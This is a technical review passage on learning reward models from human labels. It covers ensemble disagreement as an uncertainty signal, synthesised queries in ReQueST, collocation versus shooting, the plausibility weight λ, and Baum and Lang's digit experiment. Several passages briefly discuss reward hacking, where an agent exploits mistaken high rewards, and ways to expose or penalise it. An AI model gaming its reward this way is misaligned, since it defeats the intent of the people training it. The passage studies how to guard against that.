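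Disagreement correlated only weakly with error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rank the comparisons identically. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the choices it predicted with 70% confidence were right. An ensemble's confidence can therefore match its overall accuracy even when its disagreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

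Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. This criticism applies less directly to ReQueST, whose small reward networks do not start from a shared language model. Removing ReQueST's disagreement queries hurt performance on two of its three tasks, but the paper did not measure how well disagreement predicted error. ReQueST also uses queries that seek out novelty, partly because the uncertainty of neural networks is hard to estimate, especially early in training.

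Another reason not to apply the negative result directly to query synthesis is that Gleave and Irving could only select from existing pairs of summaries. They point out that synthesised pairs might have been more informative. A synthesiser can search for much larger disagreements than a fixed set contains, but their experiment does not show whether those disagreements would also correspond to larger errors.

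A newer comparison looks directly at the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers ensembles and several other methods for language reward models. Each method gives a predicted reward r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant. In an ensemble, u is the standard deviation of the members' predictions. The method counts as confident about a comparison if the intervals for the two texts do not overlap. This separates errors that the uncertainty estimate could have flagged from confident errors like the one in the worked case. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

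$$\text{RS} = \frac{\text{CT}}{W + \alpha(1-W)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-W) + \alpha W}.$$

W is the share of comparisons the model gets right, CT is the share it gets right with confidence, CF is the share it gets wrong with confidence, and α is 0.2 in the main evaluation. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 comparisons, 40 of them with confidence, and wrong on 30, 10 of them with confidence. Its score is 0.40/0.76 − 0.10/0.44 ≈ 0.30. Halving the confident errors while keeping the total errors at 30 would raise the score to about 0.41.

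*RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialisation affect performance most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling would have been better. This does not contradict Gleave and Irving's explanation, because a better starting point can make all the ensemble members more accurate while leaving them just as similar to each other. The comparison evaluates the uncertainty estimates, not the questions a system would choose with them.

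### Making the members differ

If the ensemble's members are too similar, one option is to make them differ more by bootstrapping. This helped Gleave and Irving only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. They found that enlarging the ensemble helped more, and they extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, which would take a lot of compute if each were a separate language model.

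A *hypermodel* imitates a large ensemble with less compute. It is a network that takes random noise as input and outputs the weights of another network, so each new draw of noise produces a new ensemble member. *Epistemic neural networks* generalise this idea. They take a random number or vector as an extra input, and the amount their predictions vary with this input is used in place of disagreement between members. Gleave and Irving considered hypermodels promising but did not test them. They also suggested training several smaller language models from scratch, so that the members would not all start from the same pretrained model.

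*Randomised priors* address the problem of ensemble members all making the same default prediction far from the labelled data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed them in 2018, in a paper that Gleave and Irving cite as a theoretical criticism of ordinary ensembles. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Near the labelled data, training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the labels. Further away, nothing forces the trainable network to cancel out the random one, so the members' predictions still differ. One ensemble in *RewardUQ* uses a related technique that penalises each member for moving far from its own random starting weights.

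Ensemble members can also become more similar during training. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this in REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), a method for teaching drones to perform stunts. Whenever new answers arrive, the system tests each member on them and gives the worst one new random weights before retraining. It also penalises the ensemble if the average standard deviation of its predictions moves away from a target of 0.05.

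These techniques can create disagreement, but they do not guarantee that it appears where the ensemble is uncertain. If the engineers set the average disagreement to 0.05, that average no longer shows how much the ensemble has learned. Only differences in disagreement between transitions can still be informative. A newly reset member may also disagree with the others because its predictions are worse.

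### Asking, exploring and avoiding

An agent can also use disagreement without asking anyone a question. Disagreement can serve as an *exploration bonus*, which encourages the agent to visit places where the models disagree, or as a penalty, which discourages it from going there. REC uses a bonus. At each step, the agent's reward is the average prediction plus the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the members' predictions.

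These uses differ sharply on the step where confident members split. Two members predict 0.4 and two predict −8.95, giving an average of about −4.3 and a standard deviation of about 4.7. REC's bonus would add about 3.7 on average, raising the reward to −0.5. The reward would be positive about 36% of the time, even though half the models predict a trap. A penalty of one standard deviation would lower the reward to −8.95, and the agent would keep away. A query synthesiser would instead show the step to a person, whose label could establish which prediction is right without the agent going there.

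Merk and colleagues trained their drone policies in a simulator before moving them to a real drone, so exploration did no damage. They added REC's components one at a time to an existing method, Preference PPO, and tested each version on a simulated walking robot and a simulated drone that had to fly continuous loops. They ran each version three times, with 1,000 simulated comparisons per run. The table gives the average of the best scores, with the standard deviation across runs.

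| Version | Walking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With uncertainty in the training loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
| Hand-written reward, no comparisons | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

Merk and colleagues credit the new loss and the bonus with the largest gains, but in the drone results the average fell when they added the bonus and rose sharply when they added resetting. Both changes are uncertain because there were three runs with a wide spread. They also did not test resetting without the bonus. REC uses disagreement to choose some of the pairs that people compare, but the experiment did not isolate that use either, so it provides little evidence about whether disagreement produces better questions.

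Penalties for uncertainty are common in work on language models. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that lower the reward for uncertain outputs and others that filter them out. These methods aim to prevent reward hacking by making the agent avoid places where the reward model is unreliable. Unlike a question, a penalty does not help resolve the disagreement. If half the models wrongly predict a trap in a safe place, the agent may avoid that place indefinitely.

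Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included small grid worlds. The networks in the method's ensemble predict the total future reward from an action, so this result does not directly test disagreement between reward models. The method also uses disagreement between simulated annotators. Its justification assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's weak correlations give reason to doubt this assumption for disagreement within an ensemble. If the ensemble members confidently make the same mistake, the penalty for disagreement between them is zero, and an agent that looks for high rewards with little disagreement may be drawn towards such mistakes.

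## How a query trajectory is built by optimisation

Disagreement can be used to score a trajectory, but a system that composes its own queries also has to find trajectories that score highly. On ReQueST's map, a computer could score a fine grid of positions and keep the best one. This is impractical for longer queries. In the car-racing game, each action consists of three numbers (steering, gas and brake) and a query lasts 50 steps. Even with only two settings per number, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible action sequences, more than 10⁴⁵. ReQueST instead improves a single trajectory gradually.

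In each round, the algorithm in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* searches for a high-scoring trajectory for each of four acquisition functions, one of which is disagreement. The person labels all four before the ensemble retrains. In the map task, a query is a single transition, so a round takes four labels. In car racing, a query has 50 transitions, so a round takes 200. Before the first round, the reward models for both tasks train on a few labelled demonstrations, which need not be good.

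### The model behind the search

The search runs inside a generative model of behaviour, which gives a trajectory τ the probability

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each of the others is the probability of the next state given the previous state and action. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

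The formula has no factor for how likely an agent is to choose an action. Under it, swerving onto the grass is as plausible as following the road if the next images match the steering. The search can therefore produce, without penalty, behaviour that almost never occurs in the recordings.

On the map, the hand-written model adds the move to the current position, with some random noise. In car racing, a state is a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and most settings of those numbers look like static. ReQueST therefore trains a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder network compresses an image into 32 numbers, its *latent state*, and a decoder network turns them back into an image. Training penalises poor reconstructions and latent states that are too far from a standard normal distribution.

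The search can then change latent states instead of pixels, which reduces a trajectory of 51 images from 626,688 pixel values to 1,632 latent numbers. The images tend to look more realistic because the decoder has learned to produce images like those in the recordings. A single image does not show everything about the car's situation, so the dynamics model is a recurrent network that carries a memory of 256 numbers from step to step.

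### Following the gradient

When a neural network trains, the data stay fixed and the network's weights change. Query synthesis does the opposite: the weights stay fixed and the trajectory changes. The system calculates the *gradient*, which gives the effect on the score of a small change to each number in the trajectory. It moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. ReQueST does this with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the size of the move for each number. In its general form, the search is

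$$\max_{z_0, a_0, z_1, \ldots, z_T} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where z_t is the latent state at step t, J is the acquisition function and λ is the weight on plausibility.

The calculation works backwards from the score, finding how the score depends on the reward models' outputs, how those outputs depend on the images, and how the images depend on the latent states through the decoder. If a dynamics model produced the latent states, the calculation continues through that model to the actions. Every part has to be *differentiable*, meaning that a small change to its input has a calculable effect on its output. In ReQueST's car racing task, the reward models take the latent state and the recurrent network's memory as input, so the calculation can skip the decoder, though the person still needs it to see the clip.

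A gradient does not show how to improve a trajectory when small changes to it have no effect on its score. Rahtz and colleagues, whose agent collects apples in a 3D arena, suspect that this makes the search harder when people label only the moment the agent eats an apple, because only a large and very specific change to the actions would then alter the score. They could not test this because their reward models trained on such labels were too poor. Even with a smooth score, following the gradient may lead to a trajectory that is better than similar ones but far from the best overall.

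### Collocation and shooting

In its general form, the search can change both the states and the actions, an approach called *collocation*. The plausibility term penalises actions that don't match the state changes, but it doesn't guarantee that each action really leads from one state to the next. In the alternative, *shooting*, the search can change only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model fills in the remaining states. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for latent states.

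Suppose an agent moves along a line, and its next position is its current position plus its action. A query has two steps, and its score is the sum of the predicted rewards at the two places where the agent lands. The predicted reward rises by 2 per unit of distance around the first place and by 3 around the second. In shooting, increasing the first action by 0.001 shifts both places and raises the score by 0.005, while increasing the second action by the same amount shifts only the second place and raises the score by 0.003. In collocation, the search can shift each place separately, so a shift of 0.001 raises the score by 0.002 at the first place or 0.003 at the second. If λ is 0, the actions do not have to match the positions.

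Shooting gets harder as the query gets longer. The first action affects the last state only through every state in between, so its gradient contains the product

$$\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial z_2}\,\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial a_0}.$$

In a 50-step query, 49 of these factors link one state to the next. If each were 0.9, their product would be about 0.006, and the first action would have almost no influence on the end of the query. If each were 1.1, the product would be about 107, and a tiny change to that action would greatly change the end of the query. Collocation avoids the long product because each state has its own variables, and the plausibility term links only neighbouring states.

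ReQueST uses collocation on the map, with λ set to 0. The query starts at (0, 0), and the search can put the next position anywhere. A step to (0.75, 0.75) would be more than 100 times as long as any move the agent can make. The simulated person can still label it, since the label depends only on whether the new position is in the goal, in the trap or in neither, so in effect the person labels points on the map. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that the method can build a realistic trajectory. One-step shooting would not have worked here, because it can't get more than 0.01 from the start.

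The freedom to break the dynamics can also help with planning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced LatCo, which uses collocation to plan a robot arm's actions from images. In one task, the arm has to push a thermos with a stick. Early in the search, the stick flies through the air with no physical cause, which lets LatCo find a rewarding outcome before it finds a feasible way to reach it. The penalty for breaking the dynamics then rises until the plan is feasible. LatCo solved the thermos task in 37% of attempts, while three shooting methods each solved it in at most 1%. ReQueST keeps λ fixed during a search, so a query can still contain impossible steps when the person sees it.

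Collocation did badly in a more recent comparison by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. They tested planners on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, with 500 trials per setting. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded inside the learned model, by plan length.

| Planner | 40 steps | 50 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
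|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting by random search | 61.4 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Shooting by gradient | 51.0 | 37.6 | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| Collocation (LatCo) | 15.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Their own method, GRASP | 59.0 | 43.4 | 26.2 | 10.4 |

They trace the difficulty to the gradient with respect to states. They could make a tiny change to a state far from the goal so that the model predicted that doing nothing would reach the goal at once. A search with free states can exploit such flaws instead of finding a real route. GRASP also has free states, but it blocks the gradient through the model's state input and adds random noise to the states. Letting that gradient through lowered its success rate at 40 steps from 59.0% to 46.6%.

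The two papers are not directly comparable, because Rybkin and colleagues kept training their model on the results of its plans, which could correct such flaws, while Psenka and colleagues planned with a finished model. ReQueST is closer to the second case, as its dynamics model doesn't change once querying begins.

Collocation also failed in ReQueST's car racing, where it produced trajectories that made no sense to a viewer, even with a high λ. The researchers then fixed the starting state to a real one from the recordings and stopped the search from freely choosing each latent state. Their dynamics model predicts a weighted mixture of five possible outcomes for each step. The modified search optimises the actions and the mixture weights, so it can favour an unlikely outcome but has to build the next state from the model's predictions. For the main car-racing experiments, they switched fully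 to shooting. Rahtz and colleagues also used shooting, with gradients running through the reward model and the dynamics model to the actions.

### Searching without a gradient

Some simulators are not differentiable. A physics program may contain abrupt rules for collisions or may not provide gradients. The ReQueST paper suggests gradient-free search in such cases but does not test it.

The usual choice in planning is the *cross-entropy method*, which is the random search in the table above. It draws many action sequences at random, runs each through the simulator and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then fits a distribution to those few, draws new sequences from it, and repeats. The method requires only a trajectory from the simulator and a score from the acquisition function, so it would work for query synthesis without other changes.

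The cross-entropy method often works well for short plans. On Push-T it succeeded in every trial at 10 steps and in 76% at 30, slightly ahead of GRASP. Longer plans have more combinations to sample, and its success rate fell to 30.2% at 50 steps, where shooting by gradient reached 37.6%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing how the model was trained let planning by gradient match or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. All these tests involve reaching a known goal, and finding a trajectory on which reward models disagree may be easier or harder.

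### Three other acquisition functions

ReQueST also runs the search with three acquisition functions that do not measure disagreement. One is the total predicted reward,

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat{R}(s,a,s').$$

Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward is meant to expose reward hacking. If the reward model wrongly gives a high reward to some behaviour, the search is likely to find it, and the person can correct the error with a label before any agent acts on it. This also works for errors that the whole ensemble shares, where disagreement is zero. If the prediction is right, the label confirms what the agent should do.

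Another acquisition function reverses the sign:

$$J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau).$$

Minimising predicted reward produces trajectories that show the worst behaviour according to the reward model. This is useful because the training data may contain too few unsafe examples. If only 2 of 100 labels are "unsafe", a network that never predicts "unsafe" is still right 98% of the time. Asking for labels on the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward adds unsafe examples and makes the classes more balanced.

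The paper explicitly says that J₋, unlike the other three, is not a proxy for value of information. It justifies J₋ only by its practical benefit for training neural networks. The likely reason is that an agent maximising predicted reward already avoids the places where the prediction is lowest, so confirming that such a place is bad usually leaves its plan unchanged. If the place is safe, correcting the prediction may open up a shortcut, but maximising J₋ does not target predictions that are likely to be wrong. A mistaken high prediction is more urgent to correct because it draws the agent towards the place.

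The remaining function measures novelty. It compares the query with every labelled trajectory τ′ in the data set D:

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau' \in D} \frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|} \sum_{s \in \tau,\, s' \in \tau'} -e^{-\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert}.$$

Here s′ is a state in a labelled trajectory, f is the encoder, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two latent states. A pair of states contributes −1 at distance 0, −0.37 at distance 1 and −0.05 at distance 3. Most of the gain therefore comes from moving away from nearby labelled states. Increasing the distance from 0 to 1 adds 0.63, while increasing it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

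Novelty does not depend on the reward model, so it is useful early in training, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor and its predictions of high and low reward are little more than guesses. However, a state can be new without being interesting. On the paper's third task, recognising handwritten digits, the most novel images were grainy and repeated the same few digits. They looked much like the labelled images, despite being far from them in latent space. The images with the most disagreement were coherent but ambiguous digits.

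ReQueST builds a separate query for each function. The paper notes that one could also add functions, for instance using J₊ + J_n to look for behaviour that is both new and highly rated.

### What the queries looked like

On the map, the first queries were spread fairly evenly, apart from the reward-maximising ones, which went to the upper right corner because of the reward model's early mistake about where the goal lay. After a few more labels, the four kinds separated:

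- Queries for high reward clustered inside the goal.
- Queries for low reward clustered inside the trap.
- Queries for disagreement clustered around the edges of both regions.
- Queries for novelty went to the corners of the map.

The queries inside the two regions help the reward model locate them, and those around the edges refine their shapes. If every label near the goal is "good" and every label near the trap is "unsafe", a network may extend those regions much too far, so neutral labels in the corners are useful for limiting them.

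In car racing, the person labels a step "good" if the car drives onto a new patch of road, "unsafe" if it leaves the road and "neutral" if it is on a patch it has already visited. With shooting and a fully trained reward model, the query for high reward showed the car following the road and taking a bend. The query for low reward showed it leaving the road as quickly as possible. The query for disagreement showed it driving to the edge of the road and slowing down there, which makes sense because the label changes from "good" to "unsafe" at the edge. The query for novelty showed the car standing still, since it was nearly always moving in the training data. All 50 steps of a clip like that would probably get the same label, so only one of the labels would be useful.

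Reddy, Dragan and colleagues also show clips on their project page from the more aggressive setting, with λ at 0. Most show similar behaviour in a less realistic form. The exception is the novelty query, where the car drives towards the white void beyond the edge of the game's map.

The clips also help the person decide when to stop. According to the paper, the person can stop once the best and worst behaviours look right and the queries for disagreement are hard for the person to judge too. If the models still disagree about something obvious, the models need more labels. This check is sensible, but it depends on the search. If the search gets stuck, it may show a reasonable drive and miss a much worse one that the models score higher.

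### How the finished agent plans

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm could train an agent on the finished reward model. ReQueST uses *model-predictive control*, which needs no further training because the dynamics model and the reward model already exist. At each step, the agent searches for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat{R}(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

where ŝ₀ is the current state, each later ŝ is the dynamics model's expected state after the actions so far, and H is the planning horizon. (The notation leaves out the next state, which the reward model also uses.) The agent takes only the first action, observes the real result and plans again, which keeps errors in the predictions from building up.

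The planner and the query search both use Adam. The planning horizon on the map is 500 steps, enough to travel up to 5 units and so go well around the trap. In car racing it is 50 steps, the same as the length of a query. The query for high reward there is computed in almost the same way as the agent's plan, since both use shooting to maximise predicted reward over about 50 steps. The person labelling that query is therefore judging something very close to what the agent would try to do from the same starting state.

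Rahtz and colleagues plan without gradients. Their agent samples 128 random trajectories of 100 steps from the dynamics model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. It carries out the first 50 actions, which take a little under a second in their environment, before it plans again. The method is simple, but it can only choose among the trajectories it sampled.

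ReQueST's planner scores the expected future state, which can be misleading when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a move carries the agent left or right with equal probability, and there is a trap on each side. The expected position is in the middle, so the planner scores the move as safe, although both outcomes are bad. Rybkin and colleagues built a task that shows a related problem. One goal always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 20 with a probability of 65% and −40 with a probability of 35%, for an average of −1. Planners that used the average latent state went to the two goals about equally often. A version of LatCo that planned over a distribution of future states learned to choose the safe goal.

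## Keeping imagined behaviour realistic enough to judge

A search for disagreement moves away from the labelled examples because the reward models are freer to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Without a constraint, the search can reach inputs that no person can interpret, such as an image of static or a car that dissolves into the road between two frames. Such a query still gets a high score if the reward models' predictions differ. The person then has to guess, and the reward models train on the guess as though it were a considered judgement.

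### Baum and Lang's handwritten digits

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a program to tell handwritten digits apart using synthesised images. They started from an algorithm with good theoretical guarantees. It takes an image of a 4 and an image of a 7, and asks a person about the image halfway between them, in which every pixel is the average of the two originals. If the person answers "4", the next question is about the image halfway between that one and the 7, and so on. Each answer halves the gap in which the boundary between 4s and 7s can lie, so almost all the questions are about images close to the boundary, which look least like either digit.

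*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes how Baum and Lang tried to get around this problem. They expected people to make too many mistakes if they had to type a label for each image, so they let them scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". They then compared the resulting program with five others. Three standard learning methods, which used more real digits in place of the clicks, all did better. So did a program that used no human answers and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at a right angle to the line joining them. The program that used clicks beat only one whose boundary ran through the midpoint in a random direction.

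Later accounts of the cause differ. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, writes that many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of two characters. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that people gave very inconsistent answers about blurs between a 5 and a 7, and add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Sharper images would not remove that inconsistency. This matters for ReQueST because its disagreement queries also cluster at boundaries, such as the edges of the goal and the trap on the map.

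Many researchers concluded that synthesised queries were useless in practice. Bary thinks the experiment does not justify this, since it is odd to ask a person to find the point where a digit stops being recognisable, and the program could have learned from ordinary labelled digits as well. Settles describes a case where synthesis worked well because no person had to answer. A laboratory robot designed its own experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant with a growth medium, and the label was whether the yeast thrived. The materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments would have.

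The usual remedy was to select queries from real data. Angluin and colleagues instead let the person answer "I don't know". In one version of their approach, the program may classify inputs that get this answer either way, because nobody could be sure what a blur between a 5 and a 7 is. This is less safe for a reward model, since if it predicts a high reward for an input that nobody could label, an agent may steer towards that input. "I don't know" also adds no label, so the reward models may go on disagreeing about the clip, and the next search may well produce it again unless the system records what people have skipped.

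Bary studies *local* queries, in which a program may change a real example only slightly, for instance by replacing a word in a sentence. Thirty years after the experiment, the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) still identifies the main drawback of query synthesis as producing examples that nobody can label. It suggests addressing this with generative models, which is also ReQueST's approach.

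### The plausibility term

ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The first part, J, is the acquisition function. The second is the *plausibility term*, the log-likelihood of the trajectory under the generative model, multiplied by a constant λ of zero or more. The likelihood is a product with one factor per step, so a single very improbable step can rule out an otherwise ordinary trajectory. λ determines the penalty for implausibility. If one trajectory is e ≈ 2.7 times less likely than another, it has to score more than λ higher on J for the search to prefer it.

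Suppose a query consists of one step, and the next state is a number x between 0 and 3. The reward models' disagreement is 0.3x, so it grows steadily with distance from the labelled data. The dynamics model predicts a normal distribution around 0 with a variance of 1, which makes the log-likelihood −x²/2 plus a constant. The search maximises

$$0.3x - \lambda \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The slope of this expression is 0.3 − λx, which is zero at x = 0.3/λ. If λ is below 0.1, the slope is still positive at x = 3, the upper limit, so the search stops there.

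| λ | Best x | Disagreement | Log-likelihood lost, compared with x = 0 | Times less likely than x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 or below | 3 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 90 |

Each extra unit of distance raises the disagreement by 0.3, but it lowers plausibility by a growing amount, first by 0.5, then by 1.5, then by 2.5.

Suppose the person can judge any state up to x = 1.5 and has to guess beyond that. The most useful question is the one at 1.5, which requires λ = 0.2. The formula has no term for what the person can judge, so the engineers have to find this value by trial. The right value may also change as more labels are collected. If they reduce the disagreement to 0.15x, the same λ gives x = 0.75, only half as far as the person can judge. A fixed limit on distance, as in local queries, would give 1.5 in both cases, but someone would still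 have to choose the limit.

Disagreement about three labels can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, but there is no limit to how implausible a trajectory can be. At λ = 0.1, no amount of disagreement can make up for a log-likelihood more than 11 nats below that of the most plausible trajectory. Query length also matters, because ReQueST averages disagreement over the steps but adds up their log-likelihoods. If each step lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats, the penalty is 0.5λ for a one-step query and 25λ for a 50-step query with the same average disagreement.

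*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* notes that the best λ may depend on the scale of the acquisition function. It reports that one value generally worked for all four functions, although the digit task used λ = 0.1 for disagreement and 0.01 for novelty.

### Restraints that do not depend on λ

ReQueST also restricts which trajectories the search can build. In the tasks with images, searching in latent space limits every image to what the decoder can produce, even when λ is 0. How much this helps depends on the decoder, as Zhu and Bento (2017) found with human labellers in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. They searched the generator's inputs for images close to the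 boundary between two classes. People could not confidently identify most of the resulting images for cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses, whose shapes were easier to recognise. They also used the digits 5 and 7.

Another restraint is shooting, which the ReQueST paper writes as λ = ∞. In the one-step example, as λ grows, the best x approaches 0, the state that the dynamics model predicts. If the model's noise is the same at every step, all action sequences are equally plausible when each state is the predicted one, so the choice between them depends only on J. The notation is slightly misleading because a very large λ would also favour the most common starting states, while shooting by itself does not constrain the starting state.

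In car racing, a large finite λ still gave incomprehensible queries, so the researchers restricted the search to actions and mixture weights, starting from a recorded state. The plausibility term then penalises mixture weights that depart from the dynamics model's own. If the model gives one of its five outcomes a probability of 96% and each of the others 1%, the penalty for putting all the weight on the likely outcome is −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04 nats, compared with −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats for any of the others.

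According to the paper, trajectories in this form are easier to optimise and to understand. This suggests that the original objective may have been reasonable and that the search failed to find trajectories that scored well on it. Raising λ does not help if the search gets stuck before it reaches a coherent trajectory.

### How much plausibility is best

The paper also tested different values of λ on all three tasks, with three random seeds each. In the digit task, where the program trains only on the digits 5 to 9 and then has to recognise 0 to 4, an intermediate λ worked best. In car racing, where training and use are alike, λ = ∞ worked best. On the map, the researchers tried only 0 and ∞, and had designed the task so that 0 should work and ∞ should fail. The results matched that design, which is a useful check on the code but does not show what the best compromise is.

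| Task | Change between training and use | What an implausible query looks like | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | From 5–9 to 0–4 | A malformed digit | Intermediate |
| Map | From the lower left corner to the upper right | An impossible jump to an ordinary position | 0 |
| Car racing | None | An incoherent video | ∞ |

The paper explains this pattern by distribution shift and by what people can judge. If the agent will face new situations, queries that stay close to its training environment miss the most important questions. Queries that move away from that environment are less useful if the agent will face the same situations there, and the person may not be able to understand them.

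Zhu and Bento's results support the part about distribution shift. Their method has no plausibility term apart from the generator, so it resembles a search in latent space with λ at 0. When they trained on one collection of handwritten 5s and 7s and tested on another, 350 labels were enough to beat the 70.44% accuracy of a classifier trained on all 11,000 available images. When both sets came from the same collection, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. They suspect that the search kept producing similar images near the boundary, which biased the classifier.

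The ReQueST paper's digit result probably depends on the generative model's training data. The researchers trained the model on all ten digits, although the agent's training environment contained only 5 to 9, so a 3 scored as plausible. If they had trained it only on 5 to 9, the plausibility term would probably have steered the search away from the digits the program most needed to learn, and a lower λ might have worked better.

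The part about human judgement is sensible, but this experiment didn't test it, because programs supplied all the labels. For the digits, the program was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar images in a labelled collection. It will assign a digit even to static. A person who can't read an image will skip it or guess, so the best λ for the digits might well be higher with human judges.

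### Three meanings of "plausible"

The word "plausible" can mean three things about a trajectory. It is *likely* if the recorded behaviour would often produce something similar, *possible* if the environment's rules allow every step, and *legible* if the person can see what happens and tell whether it is good. These properties often occur together, but a trajectory into the trap on ReQueST's map, which the agent never reaches, can be possible and legible without being likely.

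| Query, starting at (0, 0) | Likely | Possible | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short walk near the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A straight walk into the trap | No | Yes | Yes |
| A single jump into the trap | No | No | Yes |
| A jump to (3, 3), off the map | No | No | Doubtful |

Suppose the straight walk ends at (0.75, 0.75), inside the trap. This point is 1.06 from the start, so reaching it takes at least 107 steps. If an agent chose its directions at random, the chance that all 107 steps point within 45 degrees of the diagonal would be (1/4)¹⁰⁷, or about 1 in 10⁶⁴. A plausibility term based on the likelihood of the whole walk under past behaviour would therefore rule out almost any query about the trap.

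ReQueST's term does not do this, because it does not penalize unusual actions. A walk into the trap scores no lower than an equally long walk near the start, as long as every step moves in the direction of its action. Beyond the starting state, the term therefore mainly measures whether the trajectory is possible.

The single jump, by contrast, is nearly impossible. It has a tiny probability only because the map's dynamics include a little normally distributed noise. The paper does not give the size of the noise, but if its standard deviation were 0.01, the jump would lower the log-likelihood by about 5,500 nats. Even a λ of 0.001 would turn this into a penalty of 5.5, five times the largest possible disagreement. This is why λ had to be practically zero on the map, where queries had only one step. A query of 110 steps could have reached the trap by shooting, without any near-impossible move.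 The experiment needed unrealistic behaviour because its queries had only one step, so it doesn't show that asking about remote dangers requires such behaviour in general.

Starting every query from a recorded state, as in car racing, can bring back the bias towards likely behaviour. From (0, 0), a 50-step query can travel at most 0.5, but the upper right quarter of the map begins 0.71 away, so the queries would all be possible but would never show the trap. The engineers would have to allow longer queries or find recordings that start closer to it. A learned dynamics model can also be wrong where it has little training data, so the behaviour it predicts may not be possible.

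Legibility depends on the person and the display. A dot inside the trap is easy to label even if the jump that put it there was impossible, as long as the display shows where the trap is. Behaviour that really happened can still make a bad question. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes a method for choosing clear comparisons from stored behaviour in simulated tasks, and compares it with OPRL, which picks the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. People could tell *CLARIFY*'s pairs apart more clearly. If both methods drew their clips from the same recordings, the clips' plausibility can't explain this difference. *CLARIFY* also includes an option to skip a question, to mimic people's uncertainty.

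ReQueST's objective has no term for legibility and uses likelihood as a substitute. This works reasonably well for video, because improbable frame sequences are often garbled. On the map, however, improbable queries are as clear as the others and more useful, so likelihood is a poor substitute there.

### Showing only behaviour that some reward function favours

One alternative is to drop the plausibility term and show people only trajectories that would be optimal for some candidate reward function. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, chose this approach for a driving simulator after looking at the queries that maximise expected information. In their example, such a query asks whether the person prefers a car that repeatedly crashes into another car or one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer gives information about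 collisions and lane keeping, but because both options are absurd, it is little use for learning how drivers' preferences differ, which was the aim.

As in the method of Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, the person compares the best trajectories for two likely but different lists of reward weights. The 2021 version draws many candidate lists according to their current probabilities and picks the two, w_i and w_j, that maximise

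$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert,$$

where μ is a constant of zero or more. The first term favours probable candidates and the second favours candidates that differ from each other.

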